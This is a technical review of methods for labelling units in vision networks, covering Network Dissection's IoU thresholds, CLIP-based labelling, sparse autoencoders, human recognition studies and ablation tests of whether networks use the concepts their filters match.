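A looser threshold makes every mask larger and so changes which concepts can score well. The table compares a colour that covers 9% of all pixels, about the average for Broden's colours, with an object that covers 0.5%.

| Share of pixels in the mask | Colour: highest possible IoU | Colour: IoU of a random mask | Object: highest possible IoU | Object: IoU of a random mask |
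|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.06 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |

At Network Dissection's threshold of 0.5%, even an ideal match with the colour barely passes the cut-off of 0.04. At 10%, a random mask passes the cut-off for the colour, and a mask that covers every pixel of the object scores no higher for the object than the random mask does for the colour.

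La Rosa and colleagues found such a shift when they loosened the threshold for 100 filters from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%. Colours became more common among the labels, and objects became less common. They doubt that larger masks explain this, because colours and objects have similar average areas. But IoU adds up areas over the whole collection, and the average Broden colour appears in about 120 times as many images as the average object, so its total area is much larger. Their better argument is that activation ranges of the same size produced different kinds of labels when they came from the weakest activations instead of the strongest, so mask size can't be the whole explanation.

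### Enlarging a coarse map

Bau and colleagues apply the threshold after enlarging the activation map, while Fong and Vedaldi apply it before. The order matters because if the map is interpolated first, a higher peak stays above the threshold over a wider area.

Enlarging the activation map before applying the threshold gives strong responses more weight in the IoU, although a strong response doesn't mean that the object is large. Suppose one position in AlexNet's conv5, where positions lie 16 pixels apart, is active and all its neighbours are at zero. If the map is enlarged first, a peak 25% above the threshold leaves a spot covering about 22 pixels, and a peak at four times the threshold leaves one covering about 410. If the threshold is applied first, both peaks become 1, and enlarging the result and cutting it at one half leaves a spot of about 160 pixels in either case.

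Neither order can restore detail that the map lacks. ResNet-18's last map usually has 7 by 7 positions, each corresponding to a 32-by-32-pixel square. Suppose a filter fires at exactly one position for every light switch and never otherwise. If the mask fills that square and the switch measures 6 by 6 pixels, the IoU is 36/1,024, or 0.035. The filter would fail Network Dissection's test, even though its hit rate and positive predictive value are both 100% when each image counts as one case.

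### Missing labels and unmarked instances

A filter that responds to something without a label, such as the corner of a room, either stays unlabelled or gets the name of something that overlaps with its activity.

Annotators also overlook instances of the concepts they do name. If they mark a random half of all wheels, a perfect wheel filter keeps its hit rate of 100%, but its positive predictive value and IoU fall to 50% because half of its correct detections count as errors. For filter A on the 100-cell grid, positive predictive value would fall from 80% to 40% and IoU from 0.36 to 0.25. Random omissions don't bias the hit rate, so it is worth reporting alongside IoU. Systematic omissions can bias it. If annotators skip the smallest wheels, for example, the hit rate doesn't show whether the filter misses them.

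An experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, designed to find out how many concepts an explanation should contain, also suggests that people easily overlook concepts in photographs. They recruited 125 online workers, most of whom looked at photographs and marked which concepts on a list were present. Workers recognised 71.7% of the concepts present when the list had eight, 61.0% when it had 16 and 56.8% when it had 32, while the median time per photograph rose from 17 to 46 seconds. Professional annotators probably do better, but Broden has 1,197 concepts, far more than the longest list in the experiment.

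The workers then guessed which of four scene types the network had predicted, using a list of how much each concept counted for or against each type. They were right 64.8% of the time with eight concepts and 63.6% with 32. A separate group that saw only example pictures was right 60.0% of the time. Individual scores varied so much that a gap of four or five points could be due to chance. When participants were asked which length they preferred, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64, so the researchers recommend a maximum of 32. That limit is based mostly on preference, since recognition was already worse at 16. It also applies to explanations of a network's predictions, and a filter's formula might need a different limit.

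### Concepts that occur together

Aeroplanes usually appear against the sky or on a runway. La Rosa and colleagues note that it is hard to tell whether a neuron recognises planes or only planes in the sky. Outlines solve part of this problem by distinguishing a plane filter, whose mask lies mostly on the plane, from a sky filter, whose mask lies mostly around it, provided that the map is fine enough to separate the two. But the mask of a filter that responds to planes only when there is sky around them also lies on the plane, so researchers need photographs of planes in other places, such as hangars, to identify it.

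Filter 435 in the places network may be an example of this. Its best label is "runway" on ADE20K and "airplane" on Pascal, although both collections have labels for airplanes. The filter could respond to airplanes, to runways, or to features of a picture that contains both.

### Changing the photographs

Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how much labels depend on the image collection by running Network Dissection on the same ResNet-18, once with 19,733 photographs from ADE20K and once with 10,103 from Pascal. They compared the labels of 123 filters that passed the cut-off on both collections.

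| Filter | Label on ADE20K | Label on Pascal | IoU on ADE20K | IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | autobus | bus | 0.067 | 0.200 |
| 435 | runway | airplane | 0.071 | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | TV | 0.193 | 0.086 |

About half the filters received very different labels. The paper's main text gives the number as 60, and its appendix gives 69. The count depends on which labels are considered similar, and "runway" and "airplane" count as similar in the main text.

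Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's photographs but only 0.5% of ADE20K's. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room. The choice of photographs affects the threshold, which is set by the top 0.5% of a filter's activations on them. If a collection contains few buses, a bus filter's strongest 0.5% must include responses to other things. Filter 257 may therefore be a good bus filter whose ADE20K label describes its weaker responses.

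Ramaswamy and colleagues ruled out the possibility that these filters each respond to two things, because only seven of the 69 had an IoU above 0.04 with both labels. The test is too strict to support that conclusion. If horses cover 0.01% of a collection's pixels, a mask that covers 0.5% can't have an IoU above 0.02 with them, even if it includes every horse.

The problem doesn't show up in average scores, which barely changed when La Rosa and colleagues switched from ADE20K to Pascal. Mean IoU stayed at 0.05 for single labels and rose from 0.08 to 0.09 for three-concept formulas.

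Weighted combinations depend on the photographs too. Ramaswamy and colleagues learned one set of weights for each of 32 concepts on ADE20K and another on Pascal. The weights worked well on the collection they were learned from, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20K and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two sets for the same concept had little in common. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.08, while two random directions in a space of 512 filters typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero.

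The researchers advise using photographs that resemble the network's training data. To check the resemblance, they kept the network's features but retrained its last layer on the new photographs to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions on 75.7% of ADE20K's photographs and 63.7% of Pascal's. An explanation that uses only concept labels has less information, so it should do no better. By this measure, ADE20K is the better choice for the places network, even though Pascal gives some of the network's filters much higher IoUs.

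Their other concern is that many concepts are hard to learn, which they called low "salience" in an early version of the paper. They trained a linear classifier for each Broden concept on the features of an ImageNet network. The median average precision, adjusted for how common each concept is, was 7.6%, compared with 37.5% for the places network's own scene classes. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while "toilet" scored 39.9%, "shower" 18.8% and "bathtub" 11.1%. They argue that explaining "bathroom" in terms of bathtubs is doubtful if bathtubs are harder to recognise than bathrooms. The comparison is uneven because some concepts had barely more than ten example images, so a low score may only reflect a lack of examples. A filter label based on so few images would also be unreliable.

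### Labels from a vision-language model

Outlining concepts by hand is slow, and it limits the vocabulary. *CLIP-Dissect* replaces the outlines with CLIP, a model trained on captioned images to represent a picture and a matching text by similar lists of numbers. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, start with any collection of images and any list of words. CLIP estimates how well each word fits each image, as a probability p(t | x) for word t and image x. The researchers also run every image through the network under study and average each filter's activation map to get one number per image. A word's score for a filter is

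score(t) = Σ log(1 + q_i · (p(t | x_i) − 1)) − log p(t)

where the sum runs over images and q_i is the assumed chance that image i shows the filter's concept. They set q to 0.998 for the image that activates the filter most, lower it gradually to 0.97 for the hundredth, and use 0 for all others. An image with q = 0 adds log 1, which is nothing. To score well, a word must fit nearly all of the top 100 images. The last term penalises words that fit many of the layer's filters, so it discourages vague labels. But images outside the top 100 have no effect on the fit, so a filter loses nothing by ignoring most instances of its concept. In this respect the score resembles positive predictive value.

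CLIP-Dissect can use a much larger vocabulary. Oikarinen and Weng used it with a list of 20,000 common words to label five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took more than four hours. They also tested both methods on 267 output neurons of a places network, choosing neurons whose class names are in Broden. CLIP-Dissect named 58% of them correctly and Network Dissection 44%, although Network Dissection had no activation map to use, as in the comparison with INVERT.

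The choice of photographs also affects the names given to output neurons, for which the correct answers are known. With ImageNet's class names as the word list, CLIP-Dissect correctly named 95.0% of a ResNet-50's output neurons using ImageNet photographs, 70.5% using Broden and 46.2% using CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures.

Even 46.2% is surprisingly high, because CIFAR-100 has no pictures of dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect identified the breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons and the species for 22 of 59 bird neurons. It named a heron neuron correctly from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs, which no method based on outlines could do. But such a label depends on what CLIP associates with the pictures, since nobody has observed the neuron's response to a heron. For a hidden neuron, researchers would have no class name to check the label against.

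Describe-and-Dissect, from *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), also does without a word list. It first crops the most active areas from a neuron's top images and adds the crops to the collection. An image-captioning model describes the images that activate the neuron most, and GPT-3.5 Turbo condenses the captions into five candidate phrases. An image generator then draws ten pictures for each phrase. The method selects the phrase whose pictures best combine a high rank by the neuron's activation with a close resemblance to the neuron's original top images.

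Crowd workers rated these phrases 4.15 out of 5 on average for a ResNet-50, compared with 3.67 for CLIP-Dissect and 3.14 for Network Dissection. As in the earlier crowd studies, the workers saw only the images that activated each neuron most strongly, in this case ten per neuron. Even random words averaged 2.61 in a similar study by Oikarinen and Weng, so the baseline for such ratings is high. In a smaller comparison, the test with generated pictures raised the average only from 3.84 to 3.97.

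The ranking changes for output neurons, where the correct label is known to be the class name. Describe-and-Dissect's phrases had an average similarity of 0.46 to the class names, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning, while CLIP-Dissect's words had 0.53 in Oikarinen and Weng's tests. Bai and colleagues leave CLIP-Dissect out of this comparison because its word list may contain the class name, which is a fair objection.

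### What the averages hide

Averaging an activation map discards the location of the response. A 7-by-7 map with an activation of 49 at one position and 0 elsewhere has the same average as a map with an activation of 1 everywhere. CLIP-Dissect therefore can't distinguish a filter that responds to an animal from one that responds to the grass around it. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge this and give examples from early layers. A filter that probably detects stripes got the label "zebra", and one that probably detects blue got "underwater". The method missed that another filter responds to white backgrounds. Object outlines would have helped with that filter, because its mask would have fallen outside them.

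Describe-and-Dissect recovers some of this information through its crops, but it never measures whether the active area coincides with the named concept. For one early filter, the crops suggested only "blue", while the whole images suggested "aquatic". Bai and colleagues treat "aquatic" as the better description, although Oikarinen and Weng had counted a very similar label as a mistake. Testing the filter on images of blue cars and brown rivers would show which label fits. Generated images are less useful for this test, because an image generator asked for an aquatic scene will probably make it blue.

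Using arbitrary photographs can also produce labels that have nothing to do with the network's task. Bai and colleagues used a mixture of satellite images and ordinary photographs to label the neurons of a network that classifies satellite images. In one layer, 42% of the neurons received labels about fishing. Removing all of these neurons did not change the network's accuracy on any type of land. They probably respond very little to satellite images and got their labels from the ordinary photographs, which the network would never process in use.

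### Resampling and guarantees

Yan and colleagues propose a way to measure how much a label depends on the particular images in a collection. They draw a new collection of the same size from the original, at random and with replacement, so some images appear several times and others not at all. They then label the neuron again, and repeat both steps 100 times. For CLIP-Dissect, this adds only about 30% to the running time, because the activations need to be computed only once.

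| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection: share of runs with the most frequent label | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| Network Dissection: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | 2.1 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| CLIP-Dissect: share of runs with the most frequent label | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| CLIP-Dissect: labels needed to cover 90% of runs | 3.1 | 5.9 | 5.6 |

Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is often more stable because it uses location. The result for ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, doesn't fit this explanation. Even the most frequent label appeared in little more than a quarter of the ConvNeXt runs, so the label from a single run is very unreliable.

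To address this, they report a set of labels, adding the most frequent ones until the set covers 95 of the 100 runs. If the right label were not in the set, at least 95 runs must have returned a wrong one. This is very unlikely if each run's chance of error is low enough, and from this the researchers derive a guaranteed minimum probability that the set contains the right label.

The guarantee holds only if the right label is on the list and its true score exceeds every other label's by a sufficient margin. With Broden's 1,197 concepts and 10,000 images in the union, their formulas guarantee the right label in at least 95% of runs only if it leads by about 0.046 in IoU. Accepting an error in half the runs lowers the required lead only to 0.041. In Mu and Andreas's ResNet-18, the best single label had an average IoU of 0.059, so few filters are likely to have a lead that large. The calculation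 also treats the runs as independent, but they all draw on the same photographs, and an unrepresentative collection would bias them all in the same way.

A filter's label may therefore stay the same across resamples of one image collection but change on another collection. Filter 239, for example, could be labeled "pool table" in all 100 resamples of ADE20K and still match horses best on Pascal.

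## Whether the label belongs to a filter, a set or a learned direction

If a filter's label changes from "pool table" to "horse" when different photographs are used, the filter may respond to both. In that case, no collection of photographs will produce a single correct name, and naming the filter at all may be a mistake. Some researchers would instead name a set of filters or a direction, which is a weighted sum of all the filters in a layer.

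### Why random mixtures can look like concepts

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, made an early case against naming single units. They took images that the network had not trained on and looked for those with the highest value of

⟨φ(x), v⟩

where φ(x) is the list of a layer's activations for image x, v is a list of weights, and the brackets mean that each activation is multiplied by its weight and the products are added. If v is 1 for one unit and 0 for the rest, the result is that unit's activation. If v is random, the result is a random mixture of units.

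"Intriguing properties of neural networks" compared single units with random mixtures of units, both in AlexNet and in a network that reads handwritten digits. It found that the images that most strongly activated each were equally coherent. It described one digit unit as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and one random mixture as sensitive to an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". The paper concluded that meaning belongs to the whole space of activations and not to individual units.

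The rotation test seems to contradict Szegedy and colleagues, since random mixtures of conv5 filters matched 80% fewer concepts than the filters did. But Szegedy and colleagues judged top images by eye, while the rotation test used IoU. Suppose filter a responds to wheels with activations of up to 10, and filter b responds to sky with activations of up to 6. A mixture that adds the two and divides by √2 reaches 7.1 for the strongest wheels and 4.2 for the strongest sky. Its top images all show wheels, so a viewer would call it a wheel detector even though it also responds to sky.

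IoU also counts the weaker responses. Suppose wheels cover 100 pixels and the threshold always keeps 100 pixels. If 60 of filter a's active pixels lie on wheels, its IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. If half of the mixture's mask lies on sky and 30 of its pixels lie on wheels, the mixture's IoU is 30/170, or 0.18.

Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't explain how a unit behaves on inputs other than its top images. Their viewers could also name any pattern they noticed, such as a diagonal stroke, whereas the rotation test only counted concepts in Broden. Still, top images sometimes show a difference between single filters and rotated directions. When Zhou and colleagues compared the best detectors of five concepts before and after rotation, the single filter had both a higher IoU and more convincing top patches for most of the five.

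### Polysemantic filters and superposition

The rotation test shows that filters match concepts better than random mixtures of filters do, but many filters are still polysemantic, responding to several unrelated concepts. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) gives early examples from the dense layers of a classifier. Pictures generated to activate one fc6 neuron showed a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

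The label "dog" is too narrow for a neuron that also responds to bathtubs. "Dog OR bathtub" describes it better, but someone who sees the neuron fire still can't tell which of the two is present. A second neuron that responds to dogs and clocks would help, because a dog is the only one of the three that activates both neurons. A formula may therefore be enough to describe a polysemantic neuron, but detecting one of its concepts requires a set of neurons.

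One common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Here is the smallest case, with three features and two filters:

| At one position | Filter a | Filter b | 0.71a + 0.71b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Sky | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Dog | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Wheel and sky | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |

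Both filters are polysemantic, and neither can identify a dog on its own. The weighted sum in the last column can identify one with a threshold of 0.9, because wheels or sky alone stay below it. But wheels and sky together exceed the threshold even when there is no dog, so the weighted sum works only if features rarely occur together. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that such interference would be hard to avoid in a purely linear network, and that real networks use nonlinear steps to limit it.

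A concept may require several filters because of either superposition or composition. A note from the AI company Anthropic distinguishes the two. In its example of composition, a layer with one filter for red things and another for circles needs both to represent a red circle, although each filter has a single clear meaning. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' filter sets for object parts could reflect either superposition or composition.

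### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

If features are in superposition, researchers need a way to find their directions without knowing in advance what they are. The most popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active parts. In its basic form it computes

z = ReLU( W_enc (x − b) ),  x̂ = W_dec z + b

where x is the list of activations, x̂ is the reconstruction, b is a learned offset, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The entries of z are called latents, and there are usually more of them than there are neurons in the layer. Each row of W_enc weights all the neurons to produce one latent, much as Net2Vec weights all the filters to match one concept. Each column of W_dec is the direction that a latent adds to the reconstruction. Training minimises

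loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_j|

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity in the latents. Unlike Net2Vec, the method uses no annotations, so researchers have to name the latents afterwards.

The table above shows why the penalty helps. Given latents for wheel, sky and dog, the autoencoder can rebuild a dog's activations with the dog latent at 1, or with the wheel and sky latents at 0.71 each. The penalty is 1 for the first option and 1.41 for the second, so training pushes the autoencoder towards the dog latent. But when a wheel and sky appear together, the same penalty pushes it towards the dog latent again, which is wrong. Using the two correct latents gives a penalty of 2, while the dog latent at 1.41 rebuilds the same activations with a penalty of only 1.41.

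Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, list known failures of this kind. Concepts that occur together can merge into one latent, and one concept can split across several. A general latent can also fail to activate on cases that a more specialised latent covers. A "dog" latent might not activate on poodles, for example, which would lower its hit rate.

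Some autoencoders work on whole images and others on patches. The patch autoencoder in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024) has 49,152 latents, 64 for each dimension of CLIP's patch representation, and maps where in the picture each latent is active. Researchers can compare this map with an annotated region, as they do with a filter's activation map.

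### Whether learned directions match concepts better

Few studies have made that comparison for both directions and single filters. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) labels learned directions in vision networks by IoU, measured on a validation split. But most of the evidence on autoencoders comes from scores for whole images.

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the largest advantage for autoencoder latents over neurons. Its monosemanticity score is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight for pairs in which both images strongly activate the neuron or latent. The study measures similarity with a second image model, DINOv2. In each of the five CLIP layers tested, the best original neuron scored 0.01. The best latent scored between 0.57 and 0.86 when the autoencoder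 was no wider than the layer, and 1.00 when it was 64 times as wide.

In 1,000 comparisons between two sets of images, crowd workers judged the higher-scoring set to be more focused 79% of the time.

The score probably still exaggerates the gap between latents and neurons. It rescales each neuron's activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A CLIP neuron takes both positive and negative values, so an ordinary image may end up near 0.5 and count almost as much as a strongly activating one. A sparse latent is at exactly 0 for most images, so those images don't count. A latent that fired on only two nearly identical photographs of a parrot would score close to 1, even if it didn't fire on any other parrot.

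Klotz and colleagues found that this score barely distinguishes trained autoencoders from untrained ones. They matched latents to human annotations instead, using 312 bird attributes and 80 kinds of everyday object. They count a latent as active if its value is above zero, and score the match by F1.

They also searched for sets of up to three latents, counting a set as active if any member fires. The search picks the latent that best fits the annotations, removes the images that latent covers, and picks another for the images that remain. It stops when a new latent no longer raises F1. This works much better than taking the best individual latents. For one autoencoder with 256 latents, sets of up to ten reached an adjusted score of 0.34 on everyday objects, while the ten best individual latents together reached 0.08. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had found the same with filters.

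Sets also scored higher than single latents for every type of autoencoder. Part of this advantage is automatic, since the search adds a latent only if it improves the score. But the advantage remains after Klotz and colleagues subtract the score that an untrained autoencoder reaches with the same kind of search. So even directions learned to isolate single concepts often need to be combined. A linear classifier trained on the annotations scored higher than both single latents and sets. The study compares latents with untrained autoencoders and linear classifiers, but not with the original neurons, so it doesn't show whether latents match concepts better than neurons do.

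A good match can also depend on a concept's usual surroundings. The top images for a "sports ball" latent all showed tennis scenes, and one of them had no visible ball. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one respect, such as a bird with and without a spotted breast, and checked whether the matched latents switched on or off. For one type of autoencoder, larger versions matched the bird annotations better but responded less reliably to these changes. For everyday objects, the match scores for sets hardly predicted the results of this test.

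### What people recognise

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) asked 481 people across three online experiments to judge neurons and learned directions under the same conditions. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate a neuron or direction and nine that do not, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group.

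The directions came from non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a layer's activations as sums of a few patterns with no negative values. For each neuron, the researchers took the 300 images that activated it most and learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those images. They then kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

| Experiment | Neurons | Learned directions |
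|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, similar subjects in both groups | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG-16, similar subjects in both groups | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Controlling for subject matter is important because, if all the contrasting images show monkeys, participants can reject a new picture of a monkey without recognising any pattern in the other group. When the contrasting images came from similar categories, the advantage of directions over neurons in ResNet-50 grew from about five percentage points to nine. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. Assuming participants either recognised the pattern or guessed, they recognised it in about 52% of trials for neurons and 70% for directions.

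Whether a study tests neurons or directions can change how networks compare. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes an earlier study in which Roland Zimmermann and colleagues used this kind of task on 80 units in each of nine models and concluded that more capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret. In Colin and colleagues' experiments, neurons in ResNet-50 and VGG-16 were about equally recognisable, but directions were more recognisable in ResNet-50, the more accurate network. Its directions were also spread over more neurons, as one would expect if it used more superposition.

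These are good reasons to think that directions are easier for people to recognise, but not that they match concepts more completely. Participants saw only the images that activate a neuron or direction most and least, so the task can't measure how many instances of a concept the neuron or direction misses. Learning ten directions from one neuron's top images may also divide a broad concept into narrow ones. If a neuron responded to all dogs, the chosen direction might respond mainly to terriers. Its images would look more alike, even though "dog" was already a good label for the neuron. The experiments also included no random directions, so they don't test Szegedy and colleagues' claim.

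In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion for AlexNet using principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. A layer has no more principal components than neurons, so the components' advantage can't come from a larger pool of candidates.

Human experiments are expensive, and the automatic scores that often replace them do not agree with one another. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, had one language model describe a latent from captions of image patches and then had a language model predict the latent's activations from that description. They checked this score in a user study. The score did not correlate with the standard scores for autoencoders, which also did not correlate with one another. It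 tests each description on five strongly activating images and only five random ones, so it will often fail to show that a description is too broad.

### How a large search finds matches by chance

Learned directions and sets give researchers many more candidates than single filters do, and some will match the annotations by chance. Suppose ten of 20 photographs show wheels, and a meaningless unit has a 50% chance of firing on each photograph. It has a 0.6% chance of agreeing with the annotations on at least 16 photographs, and a 0.002% chance of agreeing on at least 19. The best of 256 such units will probably agree on at least 16, and the best of 49,152 will probably agree on at least 19. Either of these units would agree on about ten of 20 new photographs.

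Combining filters makes the problem worse. A layer of 256 filters contains 2.8 million sets of three and 8.8 billion sets of five, although sets that share filters aren't independent chances. Weighted sums are even more flexible, since 256 weights can usually reproduce any labels on 256 images, even random ones.

The remedy is to choose the combination using some images and score it on others. Fong and Vedaldi did this for Net2Vec, but apparently neither the genetic search for sets of filters nor Mu and Andreas's search for formulas did. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a statistical method to limit the expected share of false findings among the features it selects.

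A random direction can contain real information about wheels, so testing on held-out images is not enough. Random directions in a trained layer show how much of a match would exist without learning the directions, while an untrained network shows how much would exist without training the network. Klotz and colleagues used the first baseline, in the form of untrained autoencoders. Its scores rose steadily as the number of latents grew from 128 to 4,096, so they subtract these baseline scores. Trained autoencoders still scored clearly higher, so chance can't explain all of their matches.

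A tougher baseline allows some learning. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of an autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. In language models, these versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. One version let its directions move as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, so they could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to the start. But versions with fully frozen directions also scored high, so a good score is weak evidence that training found the network's own features.

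Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Klotz and colleagues saw a similar failure with purple underparts, a rare attribute of birds. None of the four images that most strongly activated the matching set of latents showed purple underparts.

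## Whether the network uses the concepts that its filters match

Even a match that holds on new photographs and beats every random baseline is only a correlation between a filter's responses and people's annotations. It doesn't show that the filter affects the network's answers. Suppose a filter fires on every bed and nothing else, but the next layer gives its output a weight of zero. The filter's IoU with beds could be perfect, yet the network would classify bedrooms just as well without it.

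### Switching filters off

To test whether a filter affects the network's output, researchers ablate it by setting its activations to zero, then measure how much worse the network performs. They usually don't retrain the network afterwards, because other filters could then take over its function. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used ablation to find their discriminative filters.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues set filters to zero in their main experiments, but also tried fixing them at their average activation. This damaged the network more than zeroing did, so the measured importance of a filter depends partly on what replaces its output.

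Morcos and colleagues removed units one at a time from three networks, one trained on handwritten digits, one on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity. If the networks relied mainly on selective units, removing those units should have done the most damage. In the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective filters tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, too, selective filters were no more important than others. They concluded that studying highly selective units may give a misleading picture of how networks work.

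This is only indirect evidence about concept labels. Class selectivity is about the classes that a network sorts images into. A good snow filter would score low on it because snow appears in many kinds of scene. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure selectivity for features such as snow. The negative correlation also came mostly from early layers, while filters that match objects are mostly in late layers, where selectivity and damage were unrelated.

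### Damage to single classes

Removing one filter can greatly reduce accuracy on a few classes while barely changing the average, as Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) showed in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of place, they removed a conv5 filter that responds to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Each class contributes only 1/365 of the average, so these two losses lower it by just 0.1 points. Removing a waterfall filter lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

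For more than half of the conv5 filters, removing the filter lowers accuracy on at least one class by over 10 percentage points. Chance inflates this figure, because each filter is judged by its worst-hit class out of 365, and each class has only 200 test photographs. Zhou and colleagues therefore repeated the test after randomly rotating the axes, as in the rotation test for concept matches. Removing a rotated direction lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class by less than removing a filter did, so chance alone can't explain the losses.

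The two studies are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing selective filters reduced overall accuracy less than removing unselective ones, but it reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class more. A filter's IoU with its best-matching concept also predicted the damage to that class, though less strongly than selectivity did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that filters that match concepts contribute to many classes.

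They also tested whether concept scores predict which class depends most on a filter. They trained a classifier on the filters of three networks, using each filter's IoU with every Broden concept, and tested it on the filters of two others. It picked the right class out of 365 for 38.7% of filters, which suggests that filters matching beds, for example, tend to help with bedrooms. But class selectivity did almost as well, at 38.1%. That is a difference of three filters out of 512, so this result is no reason to prefer concept scores.

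A small loss after ablation is hard to interpret, because other units may carry the same information. Leavitt and Morcos make this point in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), and add that ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. To find out, they trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a follow-up in which reducing selectivity made networks more robust to corrupted images.

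### Twenty filters for a ski resort

Bau and colleagues removed groups of the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16. For each of 365 scene classes, they ranked the filters by how much removing each one reduced accuracy in recognizing that class on the training images. They then removed the top-ranked filters together and tested the network on other photographs. The table shows the results for ski resorts. Guessing would give 50% in the second column and 0.27% in the third.

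| Filters removed | Telling ski resorts from other scenes | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other classes follow the same pattern. Removing the 20 most important filters for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

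The four most important filters for recognizing ski resorts match snow, mountains, houses and trees. Bau and colleagues chose these filters by how much removing them reduced the network's accuracy on ski resorts, without regard to their labels, so it is encouraging that the labels name things found at ski resorts. They conclude that the object detection in these filters is not spurious.

However, the 20 filters also matter for classes other than ski resorts. Overall accuracy fell by 0.7 points, but misclassifying every ski resort image would lower it by at most 0.27 points, so accuracy on other classes must have fallen too. This fits another of their findings, that the filters with the highest IoU tend to be important for many classes.

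### Trees and doors in generated pictures

A picture generator allows a more direct test, because researchers can choose filters by their labels and look for the labelled object in the output. In a network that generates pictures of churches, Bau and colleagues removed the 20 filters in one layer that had the highest IoU for trees, and the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. Buildings stayed in place, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had hidden them.

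They also switched on the 20 filters that best matched doors. Doors appeared on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and their size and style suited the location. Switching on the same filters in the sky or on a tree almost never produced a door. The filters can cause a door to appear, but the output of the later layers also depends on the surroundings.

Almost half of the tree pixels survived the removal of the tree filters, partly because IoU doesn't pick the filters with the largest effect. In an earlier study of such generators, *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) searched for those filters directly. They scored a set of filters by

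effect = (average area of the object with the set forced on) − (average area with the set forced off)

Removing filters chosen by this score eliminated more trees than removing the same number chosen by IoU. Removing sets of 20 filters chosen by this score erased most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, but only made tables and chairs smaller or sparser. The researchers suspect that the network has learned that a conference room always has chairs.

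### Why damage does not confirm a label

If removing a "bed" filter makes the network worse at recognizing bedrooms, the filter matters for that task, but not necessarily because it detects beds. It may also respond to pillows, curtains or bedside lamps, and ablation removes all of these responses at once, so the test can't show which of them matters. This problem is realistic because most of a typical filter's strongest activity lies outside the concept in its label.

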